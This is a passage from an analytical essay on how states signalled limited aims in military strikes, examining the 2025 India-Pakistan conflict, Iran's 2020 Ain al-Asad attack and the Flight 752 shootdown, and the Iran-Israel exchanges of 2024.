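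India's choice of locations was less restrained. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary reports that, by India's count, five of the nine sites were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Two of the Punjab sites, Muridke and Bahawalpur, lay deep inside a region that India had not struck in this way since the 1971 war. Both were linked to groups that had attacked India, so they fitted the offense. But most observers had thought them too sensitive for India to hit, and Clary reads their inclusion as a deliberate message that the old safe havens were no longer safe. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* points out that Punjab is also the heartland of Pakistan's army. Pakistan's generals could therefore find the locations alarming even if they saw restraint in the kinds of targets India hit.

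The two governments also disagreed about who had died. Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, 15 of them children. India claimed they killed more than 100 terrorists and acknowledged no civilian deaths. Clary doubts that many terrorists were present, because Pakistan had expected an attack and reportedly worked to reduce the number of people at likely targets.

Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft that night, perhaps as many as four, and India's decision to leave Pakistani air defenses alone may have contributed to the losses. A state opening a long air campaign would normally attack those defenses first, so India signaled limited aims by sparing them at greater risk to its own aircraft. Pakistan, however, had reason to credit its own pilots and missiles for the result rather than Indian restraint. India surely did not intend to lose so many aircraft, and a commander who has just lost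 several has a strong motive to attack the air defenses next time.

India's stated purpose went beyond punishing one massacre. In remarks published by the Indian Embassy in Bern (2025), the foreign secretary said that intelligence pointed to further attacks and that India had felt a "compulsion both to deter and to pre-empt". Unlike revenge, prevention has no obvious end, and Pakistan could not tell from nine damaged sites how much more force India thought prevention required.

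### From militant camps to air bases

According to India, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against military targets in fifteen places on the night of 7–8 May. The Press Information Bureau's *PAKISTAN'S BID TO ESCALATE NEGATED* (2025) repeated India's earlier statement that it would respond to such an attack. On the morning of 8 May, Indian drones targeted Pakistani air defenses, and India claimed to have disabled a radar in Lahore. Indian officials stressed that India had responded in the same domain and with the same intensity.

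India's reply looked different in Pakistan, because the Pakistani military denied having attacked India. Clary explains that the public there saw it as a second round of Indian aggression rather than a counterattack. The chief military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed the Indian account had grounds to call the response disproportionate, because Pakistan's drones had gone mostly toward smaller cities, while India's reached Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities.

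The choice of radars was ambiguous in itself. A state that wants a proportionate answer to drones may hit a radar, because few people work there and it is plainly military. A state preparing a bigger attack would hit it too, and Clary observes that each successful strike left Pakistan less able to resist a larger round. (Israel's strikes on Iranian air defenses in October 2024 raise the same question.)

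In the invented example from the previous section, a restrained opening lowered the target's estimate that its attacker was expansive from 30% to 19%. Suppose the attacker then hits radars, which 80% of expansive attackers and 40% of limited ones would do at this stage. The estimate rises to about 32%, and the target loses all the reassurance it took from the first night.

India and Pakistan attacked each other's air bases on the night of 9–10 May. The order of events is still disputed. Pakistan used larger drones than before and fired short-range ballistic missiles, though satellite images show no significant damage in India. India hit at least eleven sites, including air bases, radars and command centers. An Indian air marshal later said that his country's leaders had decided to strike "where it would hurt" after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones.

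Much of the damage was repairable. India cratered runways at two bases, and by 11 May satellite images showed repairs under way at one of them. Jeffrey Lewis, who analyzes such images, judged that the attacks had not disabled the bases. But India also hit Nur Khan, an air base near Rawalpindi. The organization that plans the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons has its offices in the same military district, more than a kilometer from the base. India may have meant to show that it could reach the area and had chosen to spare those offices. But a strike that close could also be a failed attack on the offices or a rehearsal for one. Clary finds too little evidence to say how Pakistan understood the strike, though Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared attacks on its command system next.

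India's statement of 7 May accurately described that night's targets. It could not describe those of 10 May, because India had not yet chosen them and its choice would depend on what Pakistan did. India had at least named the condition under which it would hit military sites. Without that warning, Pakistan would have had only a target list that was out of date by the fourth day.

### How the fighting stopped

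American officials were worried before the air bases came under attack. On the evening of 9 May, Indian time, Vice President Vance called Prime Minister Modi to warn of a probable escalation. Early the next morning Secretary of State Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and offered American help in starting talks. Reuters, citing the military, reported that morning that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later the defense minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

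According to a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave to parliament, Pakistan's director general of military operations first called his Indian counterpart on the hotline at 9:15 but got no answer. They spoke briefly at 1:15 in the afternoon and agreed to stop firing in a second conversation at 3:30. Throughout the crisis India had said that it was only answering attacks, and that morning its officials repeated that they would not escalate if Pakistan didn't. Pakistan could test that assurance by holding its fire.

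In a later summary, India's Press Information Bureau attributes the Pakistani call to the heavy damage India had inflicted. Clary thinks the damage mattered, along with American pressure, the offer of talks and perhaps a feeling in Pakistan that it had hit back hard enough. He also notes that most of the crucial conversations took place before anyone could have properly assessed the night's damage. Pakistan's leaders may have decided to stop while knowing little about what their own missiles had hit, so a careful assessment of the damage is unlikely to have settled the matter.

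Nevertheless, the fighting stayed within limits. The two armies did not exchange fire along their border outside Kashmir, and the two navies moved ships but did not attack with them. No crewed aircraft appears to have crossed into the other side's airspace, though fear of air defenses explains that at least as well as restraint does. In Kashmir, the armies shelled each other and nearby villages but didn't try to seize territory. The conflict killed fewer than 200 people, and the shelling killed more than 50 of them, perhaps the majority. When India and Pakistan began striking air bases, they still targeted only military sites and used only weapons fired from a distance. Clary concludes that both sides sometimes misjudged a step on the escalation ladder, but neither accidentally climbed several steps at once.

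*Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), published by the British think tank BASIC, draws on the think tank's earlier work on how such crises have ended. In that account, calm depends on each side's confidence that the other won't force it into a humiliating defeat or a nuclear exchange, and a shared fear of nuclear war supports that confidence. Target choices helped preserve it in 2025, but the two governments also had decades of experience of each other's crises, a working military hotline and an outside power that both were willing to listen to.

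## What did warning the enemy achieve at Ain al-Asad in 2020, and what went wrong?

India waited until after its strikes to tell Pakistan that they were limited. In January 2020 Iran gave some notice beforehand by telling Iraq that it was about to attack American forces there. Afterwards it told Washington that it had finished. The United States didn't strike back, but Iran's air defense crews still expected it to. About four hours after the attack, one of them shot down a passenger plane leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

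### From Soleimani's death to the missiles

On 3 January an American drone killed Major General Qassem Soleimani as he left Baghdad's airport. He led the Quds Force, the arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) that operates abroad. Frank McKenzie, the Marine general who commanded American forces in the Middle East, said in CBS News' *Inside the attack that almost sent the U.S. to war with Iran* that Soleimani had been planning attacks on Americans that were perhaps only hours or days away. McKenzie was sure that Iran would retaliate for the killing.

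The United States has no embassy in Tehran and sends messages through the Swiss one. *Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis* (Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon, 2020) reported that within hours of the killing, Washington sent an encrypted fax urging Iran not to escalate. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, reacted angrily and called the American secretary of state a bully, but two days later he sent a calmer reply. Officials in both countries described the messages that followed as far more measured than their leaders' public statements. The messages still didn't persuade Iran not to retaliate.

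Shortly after midnight on 8 January, Iran verbally warned Iraq's prime minister, Adel Abdul Mahdi. According to his office, Iran said its response had begun or was about to begin, and that it would be limited to places where American forces were. Iran didn't name the places. The first missile landed at 1:34 a.m. at Ain al-Asad, an air base west of Baghdad that housed about 2,000 American troops.

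The Americans had learned of the attack on their own some hours earlier, by watching Iran move and fuel its ballistic missiles. An intelligence officer told Major Alan Johnson, who was at the base, that Iran was fueling 27 missiles and intended to level it. Ain al-Asad had no defense against ballistic missiles, so its commanders sent away about 1,000 troops and more than 50 aircraft. About as many troops stayed in case a ground assault followed.

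McKenzie timed the evacuation so that Iran would not notice it. Iran was buying commercial satellite pictures of the base, so he waited until the Iranians had downloaded the last one of the day. American early-warning satellites also helped troops reach shelter, according to The War Zone's *Everything New We Just Learned About The 2020 Iranian Missile Attack*. WBUR's *The Aftermath Of Iran's Missile Attack On An Iraqi Base* puts the final warning at roughly 15 minutes.

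### How many missiles, and how many injured?

Iran most likely fired 16 missiles, 11 of which landed at Ain al-Asad. CBS News reported these figures in 2021. Stars and Stripes' *New footage shows Iran’s missile strike on US compound in Iraq* adds that at least one hit a base at Irbil in northern Iraq, so at most four missed both bases. In the first days after the attack, the Washington Times (2020) reported 15 missiles and Iraq's military counted 22, a figure that a Canadian government report later repeated. The bombardment lasted 80 minutes from the first launch to the last impact, though Iran claimed it took about five.

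No American died, and officials initially said nobody was hurt. Over the next hours and days, soldiers began to vomit and complain of headaches. The Pentagon reported 34 cases of traumatic brain injury on 24 January and raised the count to 109 on 10 February. The final count was 110 (Iran Times, 2021). The early reports were wrong because a blast can injure the brain without leaving a visible wound.

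McKenzie estimated that without the evacuation he might have "lost" 20 to 30 aircraft and 100 to 150 people. The headline of *Al Asad Missile Attack Nearly Killed 150 US Troops, Destroyed 30 Aircraft* (2021) describes these people as killed, but CBS News' *Who would live and who would die* gives the same estimate as "killed or wounded". The attack caused 110 brain injuries even with half the troops gone, so McKenzie presumably meant deaths or much more serious wounds.

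### Did Iran intend to kill Americans?

Iran later claimed that it had aimed its missiles to avoid killing anyone. By that account, Ain al-Asad was a telegraphed strike, in which the attacker lets the target learn the time or place beforehand. The purpose would have been face-saving retaliation, a response that looks strong enough at home and mild enough abroad to end an exchange. Iranian state television falsely reported that the missiles had killed 80 Americans, which may have helped satisfy people who wanted revenge.

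Some of the evidence fits this account. Iran did warn Iraq, and it fired only 16 missiles after fueling a reported 27. It chose weapons that take time to fuel, and it probably knew that American satellites could watch them do it. But Iran did not name a base in its warning, which came less than two hours before the first impact. The 11 other missiles may have been faulty, or Iran may have kept them for a second round.

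McKenzie believes that Iran expected to destroy aircraft and kill Americans. The last picture Iran bought of the base would have shown aircraft on the ground and people at work. Its missiles hit hangars, offices, living quarters and dining halls, and McKenzie judged that they landed "pretty much where they wanted to hit". If Iran had been determined to kill nobody, it would have wanted some sign that the living quarters were empty at 1:30 in the morning. The length of the bombardment added to the danger. Fire forced Johnson's group out of a bunker, and they were running across open ground when loudspeakers warned of more missiles.

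McKenzie isn't a neutral witness, since his decision to evacuate looks better if Iran was trying to kill. But Iran had at least as strong a motive to claim afterwards that it had been careful. The evidence seems to fit best with the view that Iran was willing to kill Americans but could accept none dying. Its message to Baghdad identified the target and may have allowed Iran to say that it had given notice. The message did much less to protect the Americans, who survived because of U.S. intelligence and a good deal of luck.

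The warning doesn't seem to have reassured the American commander, McKenzie, either. He was preparing for an enemy that wanted to hit his aircraft, and he hid the evacuation because he feared that Iran would adjust its plans if it saw them leave. Iran warned more openly before it struck the American base at Al Udeid in 2025.

### Why Washington did not reply

McKenzie said that the United States had a plan to retaliate if Americans died. None had, so President Trump could stop without appearing to ignore American deaths. He had also already killed Soleimani, so the United States had what it wanted at the start and could keep it by ending the exchange.

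Iran made it easier to end the exchange. Right after the attack, it sent another encrypted fax through the Swiss embassy saying that its retaliation for Soleimani would end there, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*. Zarif said publicly that Iran had "concluded" its response and didn't want a war. Later that day, Trump said Iran appeared to be standing down, and he imposed more sanctions instead of ordering a strike.

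The fax probably mattered less than the absence of deaths. Johnson sheltered with roughly 40 others in a bunker built for about ten people. Had a missile hit it, Trump would have received the same fax, but his generals had a retaliation plan ready. The slow diagnosis of the injuries may also have helped, because Trump decided not to retaliate while officials still believed that nobody was hurt. The Pentagon did not report the total of 109 brain injuries until a month after the crisis ended.

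### How Iran shot down Flight 752

Iran's commanders did not rely on American restraint, so they put their air defenses on the highest alert and moved mobile launchers to positions around Tehran. One was a Russian-made Tor-M1, a short-range system with its own radar and missiles, placed near the route airliners take from the city's main international airport.

There are two main accounts of what followed. Iran's investigators, who had access to the crash site and the records, published a factual report, the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), and a final report in March 2021. They treated the military's conduct as largely outside their task. Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, published its own analysis in June 2021, the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). The Canadian team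 had classified intelligence but couldn't examine the site or question the missile crew. It found no reason to doubt the times in Iran's reports, except for when the missile crew moved the launcher and switched it on.

| Tehran time, 8 January | Event |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | The launcher arrives west of Tehran |
| About 02:00 | Iran fires at the bases in Iraq |
| 03:40 | The American aviation regulator bars US airlines from Tehran's airspace |
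| About 04:00 | Iran's military takes over the approval of departures |
| 04:54 | The crew moves the launcher 100 meters, according to Iran |
| 05:00–05:39 | Four airliners take off safely |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off for Kyiv |
| 06:13:56 | The launcher's operator detects it |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to his command, according to Iran |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second |
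| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, said that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire" and that the air defense network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times and told all units to be vigilant. No American missiles were coming, so the operator was watching his screen after repeated false alarms, in a vehicle that an attacker would probably try to destroy first.

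Iran's military judged the risk of mistaking an airliner near Tehran for an enemy to be low, so it let flights continue. It considered the risk high near the Iraqi border, but didn't clear the air routes there until about three hours after its attack. At Tehran's airport, its only safeguard was to require military approval for each departure. Flight 752 received that approval, but the Government of Canada points out that Iran has never shown that anyone passed the flight's details on to the launcher crew. By the time the flight was approved, the American regulator had ordered American airlines to stay away because of the danger of "miscalculation or misidentification", but it didn't send such orders to Ukraine.

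A Tor-M1 launcher needs an accurate north reference to show a target's direction correctly. Iran's factual report blames the crew for misaligning the launcher by 107 degrees, though the final report gives the error as 105. The aircraft had just left Tehran's airport and was southeast of the launcher, at a bearing of 143 degrees. The screen showed it to the southwest, at 250 degrees, so it seemed to be approaching from the direction of Iraq.

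Iran says the error arose when the crew moved the launcher at 04:54. The Canadian team doubts this, because such a short move doesn't normally require a new alignment. It also argues that the operator's commanders should have noticed the error, since the four airliners that left after 05:00 would have appeared in the wrong place too. Iran answers that the launcher was on standby until 06:07. The Canadians find it hard to believe that a crew on the highest alert left its system inactive for more than an hour.

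According to Iran, the operator tried to report the target to his command, but the message didn't get through. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was jammed or overloaded. The Canadian team couldn't confirm that the operator ever sent the message. It found no evidence of jamming and thought that, if the link did fail, the more likely cause was the volume of messages the alert had produced.

Iran's rules forbade the operator to fire if he couldn't reach his command, but he fired 20 seconds after the failed report and 43 seconds after he first detected the plane. Hajizadeh said the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The misalignment explains why the plane seemed to come from the wrong direction, but it should not have made a climbing airliner look like an incoming missile. When the first missile didn't bring the plane down, the operator fired another.

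Iran's factual report describes the disaster as a chain of four errors (the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the unauthorized launch) that could have stopped at any one of them. The high alert on 8 January probably made this chain more likely. It had put the launcher at a temporary site, led the operator to expect cruise missiles and perhaps overloaded the network. As an invented example, suppose that each of four independent safeguards fails one time in 20 on an ordinary night. All four then fail together once in 160,000 cases. If a high alert raises each failure rate to one in four, they fail together once in 256. Iran's final report comes close to admitting the alert's role when it refers to "the threats caused by the alertness of defense forces", in a passage reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network.

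### What Canada and Ukraine disputed

Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane. They said an engine had caught fire and dismissed reports of a missile as psychological warfare, while bulldozers cleared the crash site. On 11 January, Tehran time, Iran admitted that its forces had shot the plane down and blamed human error. Zarif said the error came during a crisis caused by American "adventurism".

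Canada accepts much of this later account. Its team found no evidence that anyone planned or ordered the attack on the plane, and it thinks the operator probably mistook the plane for a threat. It mainly objects that Iran blamed one man for decisions made far above him, such as placing launchers on high alert beside an open airport. It also complains that Iran gave almost no information about the operator's training, the rest of his crew or his commanders.

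Ukraine objected when Iran's final report tried to put part of the blame on Ukraine International Airlines. The report suggested that the airline should have followed events on social media and made its own assessment of the danger. The airline replied that Iran had given it no warning, and no other airline with flights leaving Tehran that day had restricted them on such grounds. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called the report a cynical attempt to hide the true causes. Ukraine's objection is persuasive, because only Iran's military knew where the launchers were and what orders their crews had.

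### Forces still waiting for the reply

Iran's message that it had finished gave the launcher crew no reason to relax, because the crew needed to know whether the United States would strike back, and nobody in Tehran knew that yet. Trump posted "All is well!" at about 9:45 p.m. in Washington (6:15 a.m. in Tehran), after Flight 752 had been hit. Nearly 14 hours later, he announced that Iran appeared to be standing down.

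The day after a strike is therefore dangerous for an attacker that wants to show limited aims. Staying quiet that day could reassure its target, but its own forces are likely to be most nervous then. If the operator had fired at an American surveillance aircraft, Washington could easily have taken his mistake for a second attack, a few hours after Iran had promised not to attack again.

The danger isn't unique to Iran. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran's commanders knew that case well, and they could have closed Tehran's airspace as soon as their missiles landed in Iraq. Closing it earlier might have warned the Americans of the attack, but once the missiles had landed, a closure could no longer give the attack away.

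## How did Iran and Israel keep their exchanges of 2024 bounded?

The crisis of January 2020 ended after one Iranian strike because the United States did not answer it. In 2024 Iran and Israel exchanged strikes twice. Iran attacked on the night of 13–14 April and Israel answered on 19 April. Iran attacked again on 1 October and Israel answered on 26 October. Each exchange ended with Israel's response, although both governments had the weapons to continue. Signals of restraint probably contributed, but so did Israel's missile defenses, American pressure and, by the end of October, the poor state of Iran's air defenses.

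### Iran's attack of 13–14 April

On 1 April an Israeli airstrike on Iran's diplomatic compound in Damascus killed seven IRGC officers, including General Mohammad Reza Zahedi, who ran Iran's support for militant groups in Syria and Lebanon. Iran promised revenge, but its foreign minister, Hossein Amirabdollahian, used a visit to Oman to tell Washington that the response would aim to avoid a major escalation, according to Iranian sources cited in Dawn's *Iran aims to contain fallout in Israel response, will not be hasty* (2024).

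In the attack that followed, Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, according to *Iran's Attempt to Hit Israel with a Russian-Style Strike Package Failed...for Now* (Carter and Kagan, 2024). Iran said it was aiming at the Nevatim and Ramon air bases in southern Israel and an intelligence center on Mount Hermon in the far north. Aircraft from Israel, the United States, Britain, France and Jordan shot down nearly all the drones. Fetter and Wright (2025) estimate in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* that nine or ten ballistic missiles got through.

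Those missiles did little harm. At Nevatim they damaged a transport aircraft, a taxiway and some empty storage buildings, according to The Times of Israel's *Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia, provided intelligence on Iran attack*. The one reported casualty was a seven-year-old girl, who Israeli authorities said was critically injured by a falling rocket booster. Iran couldn't control where debris fell, even if it chose targets far from towns.

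While its attack was still under way, Iran told Washington through the Swiss that it would be finished once the attack ended. A senior American official described this message the next day in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Iran's Attacks* (2024). Iran had faxed a similar assurance in 2020, but only after the last missile landed. The 2024 message arrived before anyone knew how many people the missiles would kill, so it couldn't have ended the crisis that night.

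### Did Iran give 72 hours' notice?

Amirabdollahian said the day after the attack that Iran had given its neighbors and the United States 72 hours' notice. The same senior American official called this "absolutely not true". John Kirby, the White House national security spokesman, said in *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2024) that messages had passed in both directions, but that Iran had sent nothing on timing, targets or type of response "to us or to anyone else".

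Officials elsewhere in the region gave a different account. Two Iraqi sources told Reuters that Iran had informed Baghdad of the strikes at least three days ahead and had given the exact timing some hours before, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Iran says it gave warning before attacking Israel*. The Times of Israel cited a Wall Street Journal report that Iranian officials had told Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states about the planned attack and its timing two days ahead, and that this information reached the United States. A Turkish diplomatic source said in Arab News' *Iran says it gave warning before attacking Israel* that Turkey had carried messages between Washington and Tehran, and that Iran had said it "would not go beyond" a response to the Damascus strike.

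The narrower American claim, that Iran never told Washington directly what it would hit and when, is compatible with all of this, but Kirby's broader claim is not. When a reporter pointed out that the accounts came from Turkey and Iraq, both friendly to Washington, Kirby said he couldn't explain the discrepancy. Iran and the United States also had reasons to slant their accounts. Iran's attack had largely failed, so Iran gained by suggesting that it had wanted the defenders to be ready. The Biden administration wanted credit for the defense, and in the same briefing Kirby asked Congress to pay for more Israeli interceptors.

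Iran may also have warned its neighbors to protect airliners. Baghdad used the notice to close its airspace, and Iran warned the Gulf states so that they could secure theirs. Iran knew from Flight 752 that an airliner could be shot down on such a night. It almost certainly expected word to reach Washington once it had told half a dozen governments, but a warning meant to protect airliners doesn't prove that Iran wanted Israel's defenses to succeed.

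### Was the April attack theater?

Several analysts concluded that Iran had never meant to do much damage. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses suggests that the attack may have been designed to fail. His *Chicken Versus Bumper Cars in Conflict Escalation* (2025) calls this kind of strike "performative aggression." Michael DiMino of the think tank Defense Priorities called it a "Goldilocks" response, forceful enough to count as a reprisal without setting off a war. *Misinterpret Iran's signals of restraint at your peril*, an essay in The Hill, argues that the low impact of both Iranian attacks in 2024 was deliberate, and that Western officials flattered themselves by crediting their own technology.

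Carter and Kagan take the opposite view. They write that the attack "was designed to succeed, not to fail", and that Iran had copied its design from Russia. Russian forces had repeatedly sent slow drones and cruise missiles against Ukraine to distract and overwhelm air defenses, so that more ballistic missiles, which are much harder to shoot down, would reach their targets.

Iran launched its slow drones before its missiles, an order that fits either an attempt to give warning or an attempt to make everything arrive together. Those who see the attack as theater often cite the drones as evidence. Stimson Center's *Iran Limited Response Pleases Hardliners and Used Channels with the US* treats them as a sign that Iran had calculated its attack, and possibly even coordinated it with Washington. But a drone flying at 200 kilometers an hour needs five hours to cross the roughly 1,000 kilometers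 between Iran and Israel, while a ballistic missile needs only minutes. An attacker that wants both to arrive together must therefore launch the drones hours early, even if it has no wish to give warning.

More than 100 ballistic missiles were in the air at once, and Kirby said that before the attack, that many were presumed able to overwhelm even the best defenses. If the defenders weren't sure they could stop the missiles, Iran can't have counted on them to do so. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Retaliation*, Michael Eisenstadt accepts that Iran signaled the attack in advance but denies that it was symbolic. He argues that a few dozen drones and missiles would have made an impressive display, and that Iran needed a large salvo to be sure that some would get through.

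American officials said that about half of Iran's ballistic missiles failed to launch, failed in flight or crashed short of Israel. This failure rate is harder to use as evidence of Iran's intent, because faulty missiles crash regardless of what Iran intended. But it does weaken one step in Carter and Kagan's reasoning. They wrote the day after the attack, when the defenses seemed to have stopped nearly all of about 120 missiles, and inferred that Iran had underestimated those defenses. If half the missiles failed, Iran may have misjudged its own equipment at least as badly.

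If 60 missiles reached Israel, a defense that stopped 85% of them would let nine through. One that stopped 16%, which is Carter and Kagan's figure for Ukraine's recent record against Russian ballistic missiles, would let about 50 through. Iranian planners could sincerely have expected anything in between. The number they expected would do much to settle the dispute, but they haven't published it.

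Iran's choice of targets is the best evidence of restraint, since none of the three sites was near a densely populated area. Within a site, though, Iran had little control over whether a missile hit a hangar or the barracks. It claims that its Emad missile lands within 50 meters of its aim point, but analysts who studied the April impacts estimated the error at about a kilometer.

Iran seems to have wanted to damage military bases, and to have accepted the risk of killing people there, without wanting a war. Carter and Kagan similarly think Iran sought significant damage, but not enough to trigger a massive Israeli reply. If so, the attack was a serious attempt to do harm with limited aims, so it was not "theater", and it was not bound to lead to escalation.

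### Israel's reply near Isfahan

Israel's war cabinet reportedly considered a range of responses, including strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. It shelved the most severe options after President Biden called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. "You got a win. Take the win," Biden told him, according to an American official cited in The Iran Primer's *Limited Strike by Israel, Muted Response from Iran*. Biden added that the United States would not join an attack on Iran. Russia's foreign minister said Russian officials had told the Israelis that Iran did not want escalation.

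On 19 April Israeli aircraft fired three missiles at a radar in Isfahan province, a senior American official told ABC News. The radar belonged to a Russian-made S-300 air defense system and was linked to the protection of the nuclear facility at Natanz. Satellite images later showed damage to an S-300 radar at an air base in the province. Iran said it had shot down a few small drones and that nobody was hurt. International inspectors confirmed that the nuclear sites were intact.

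There is no sign that Israel warned Iran. Italy's foreign minister said Israel told Washington "at the last minute". DW's *US received advance notice of Israel's reported Iran strike* (2024), citing CNN, reports that an American official said that Washington had not endorsed the operation and that the target was not nuclear.

Israel's government then said almost nothing, and Iranian media and some officials blamed "infiltrators". A senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran had no plans to retaliate. This silence helped both sides. That month the IRGC's commander, Hossein Salami, had announced a new rule that Iran would respond reciprocally to any attack on its people, property or interests. As long as Iran insisted that only some quadcopters had appeared over Isfahan, it could let the strike pass without openly breaking the rule, even though its generals knew that Israel had hit a radar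 protecting one of their most valuable sites.

An arrangement like this needs discipline from people who may not want it to work. Israel's national security minister, Itamar Ben Gvir, had demanded an overwhelming response, then posted one Hebrew word meaning "weak". The opposition leader, Yair Lapid, complained that Ben Gvir had mocked Israel "from Tehran to Washington". If Netanyahu had felt obliged to prove his minister wrong by publishing details of the strike, Iran would have found it much harder to blame infiltrators.

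Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, had written before the Isfahan strike that calculation, preparation and "a degree of luck" had left everyone a way to save face. The strike kept that option open, but the two sides had agreed on nothing about the future. Iran had promised only to end its retaliation for the attack in Damascus. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli intelligence officer, asked in The Iran Primer what would happen when Israel next attacked Iranians in Syria or elsewhere, since nobody knew Iran's new red lines.

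### Iran's salvo of 1 October

Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas, was assassinated in Tehran in July. On 27 September an Israeli strike in Beirut killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, and the IRGC general Abbas Nilforoushan. The New Arab's *Israel 'warned Iran' that it was about to strike* lists all three deaths as Iran's reasons for attacking again.

On 1 October Iran launched 181 ballistic missiles, by Israel's count, and no drones. Fetter and Wright say that Israelis had ample warning and could take shelter, but they do not attribute this to any Iranian message. Without drones in the attack, Israel also did not have hours to watch it approach, as it had in April.

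Iran said it had aimed at the Nevatim, Tel Nof and Hatzerim air bases. At least 32 missiles hit Nevatim but did not close it, and three reportedly hit Tel Nof. Others landed around the headquarters of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and a nearby military intelligence center, both in northern Tel Aviv. Fetter and Wright think these were probably targets too. One missile landed 7.5 kilometers from the Mossad building and reportedly damaged 100 homes. Israelis filed about 2,500 damage claims worth some $50 million. Very few people in Israel were seriously injured, and Tallis counts two deaths from the attack.

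American officials called this a significant escalation. In the White House's *Background Press Call on Israel's Targeted Strikes Against Military Targets in Iran* (2024), one claimed that Iran had focused "primarily on densely populated areas" in Tel Aviv. Fetter and Wright's estimates don't support "primarily". They think that about 165 missiles flew successfully and that 50 to 65 of those, or 30% to 40%, threatened the Tel Aviv area, which also includes the Tel Nof air base. But Iran had moved from targeting remote sites in April to targeting office buildings in a large city, with missiles that could miss by kilometers. If it was still trying to avoid civilian deaths, it was taking a far greater risk of causing them.

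### What Israel told Iran before 26 October

Israel waited more than three weeks to reply. During that time, the United States and its partners imposed new sanctions on Iran, and the US sent Israel a THAAD battery, which shoots down ballistic missiles. Biden urged Netanyahu to design a response that would deter further attacks without making escalation more likely. The two governments eventually agreed on what kinds of targets Israel would hit, with oil and nuclear facilities "off the table", Israeli and American officials said in Axios' *U.S. warns Iran* (2024).

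Israel then told Iran in advance roughly what it would attack, according to Axios' *Israel sent message to Iran ahead of attack and warned against response* (2024). Axios cites three unnamed sources, and Netanyahu's office did not comment. One source said Israel told Iran which kinds of target it would hit and which it would not. The other two said Israel warned that it would strike much harder if Iran retaliated, especially if Iran killed or injured Israeli civilians. Israel sent the messages through several third parties. One source said the Dutch foreign minister was among them. A few hours before the attack, he said publicly that he had spoken to his Iranian counterpart and urged restraint.

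If the report is right, Israel's message was the clearest signal of limited aims in any of the four moves. It combined a threat with an assurance, as Schelling advised, and Iran could check it within hours. If Israel had bombed an oil terminal that night, Iran and the governments that had carried the message would have known it was a lie. Israel also sent its message before it struck, unlike India, which issued its statement of May 2025 after its first strikes. Iran therefore still had time to plan a reply that depended on what Israel hit.

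Israel attacked in three waves before dawn on 26 October. The first struck air defenses, and the second and third struck missile and drone bases and weapons factories. Iran first reported that two soldiers had been killed, and later raised the toll to at least five people. It said it had defeated the attack and suffered "limited damage". An American official announced that Israel's response was complete and that the direct exchange should end there.

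Israel seems to have kept to the list, but the list left out the strikes' most lasting effect. Eisenstadt says that Israel knocked out the radars that guided S-300 missiles at five sites, four protecting nuclear and missile production facilities around Tehran and one protecting petrochemical plants near Abadan. Israel had spared Iran's nuclear and oil facilities but made some of the country's most valuable sites easier to bomb later. Iranian planners could therefore believe the message and still be more worried after the attack than before.

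Iran did not retaliate militarily, though for a time it seemed likely to. In the following week its supreme leader threatened "a crushing response", and Israeli intelligence suggested that Iran was preparing an attack from Iraqi territory. Washington had helped to limit Israel's attack earlier in October. The Times of Israel's *US warned Iran it won't be able to restrain Israel* reported that, according to an American official, Washington had now warned Iran that it could not ensure the next Israeli strike would be as carefully limited.

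Eisenstadt has a simpler explanation for Iran's restraint. Iran's leaders knew it was foolish to invite another attack when Israeli aircraft could operate over their country with impunity, so they increased production of highly enriched uranium instead. The advance message may have helped them decide that nothing worse was coming that night, but the destroyed radars gave them a strong reason to hold back even if they hadn't believed the message.

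### When defenses hide the attacker's intent

The two Iranian attacks show that damage is a poor measure of intent when the target can intercept the missiles. The table gives Fetter and Wright's estimates. The October interception rate covers only the Tel Aviv area, where Israel was most likely to try to stop every missile.

| Ballistic missiles | 13–14 April | 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Fired | 110–130 | 181 |
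| Failed on their own | About half | About 10% |
| Hit Israel | 9–10 | At least 41 |
| Share intercepted, of those the defenses tried to stop | 80–87% | 80–86% |

At least four times as many missiles hit Israel in October as in April, though the defenses performed about equally well. This was partly because Iran fired more missiles and used more of its newer, more reliable types. Israel's choices may also have contributed. Fetter and Wright suggest that the defenders let many missiles fall on Nevatim because air bases are hard to damage with conventional warheads and interceptors are scarce. Modern War Institute's *Iran's October Surprise* also finds signs that Israel was saving interceptors. The 32 impacts at Nevatim therefore reflect Israeli priorities as well as Iranian intentions.

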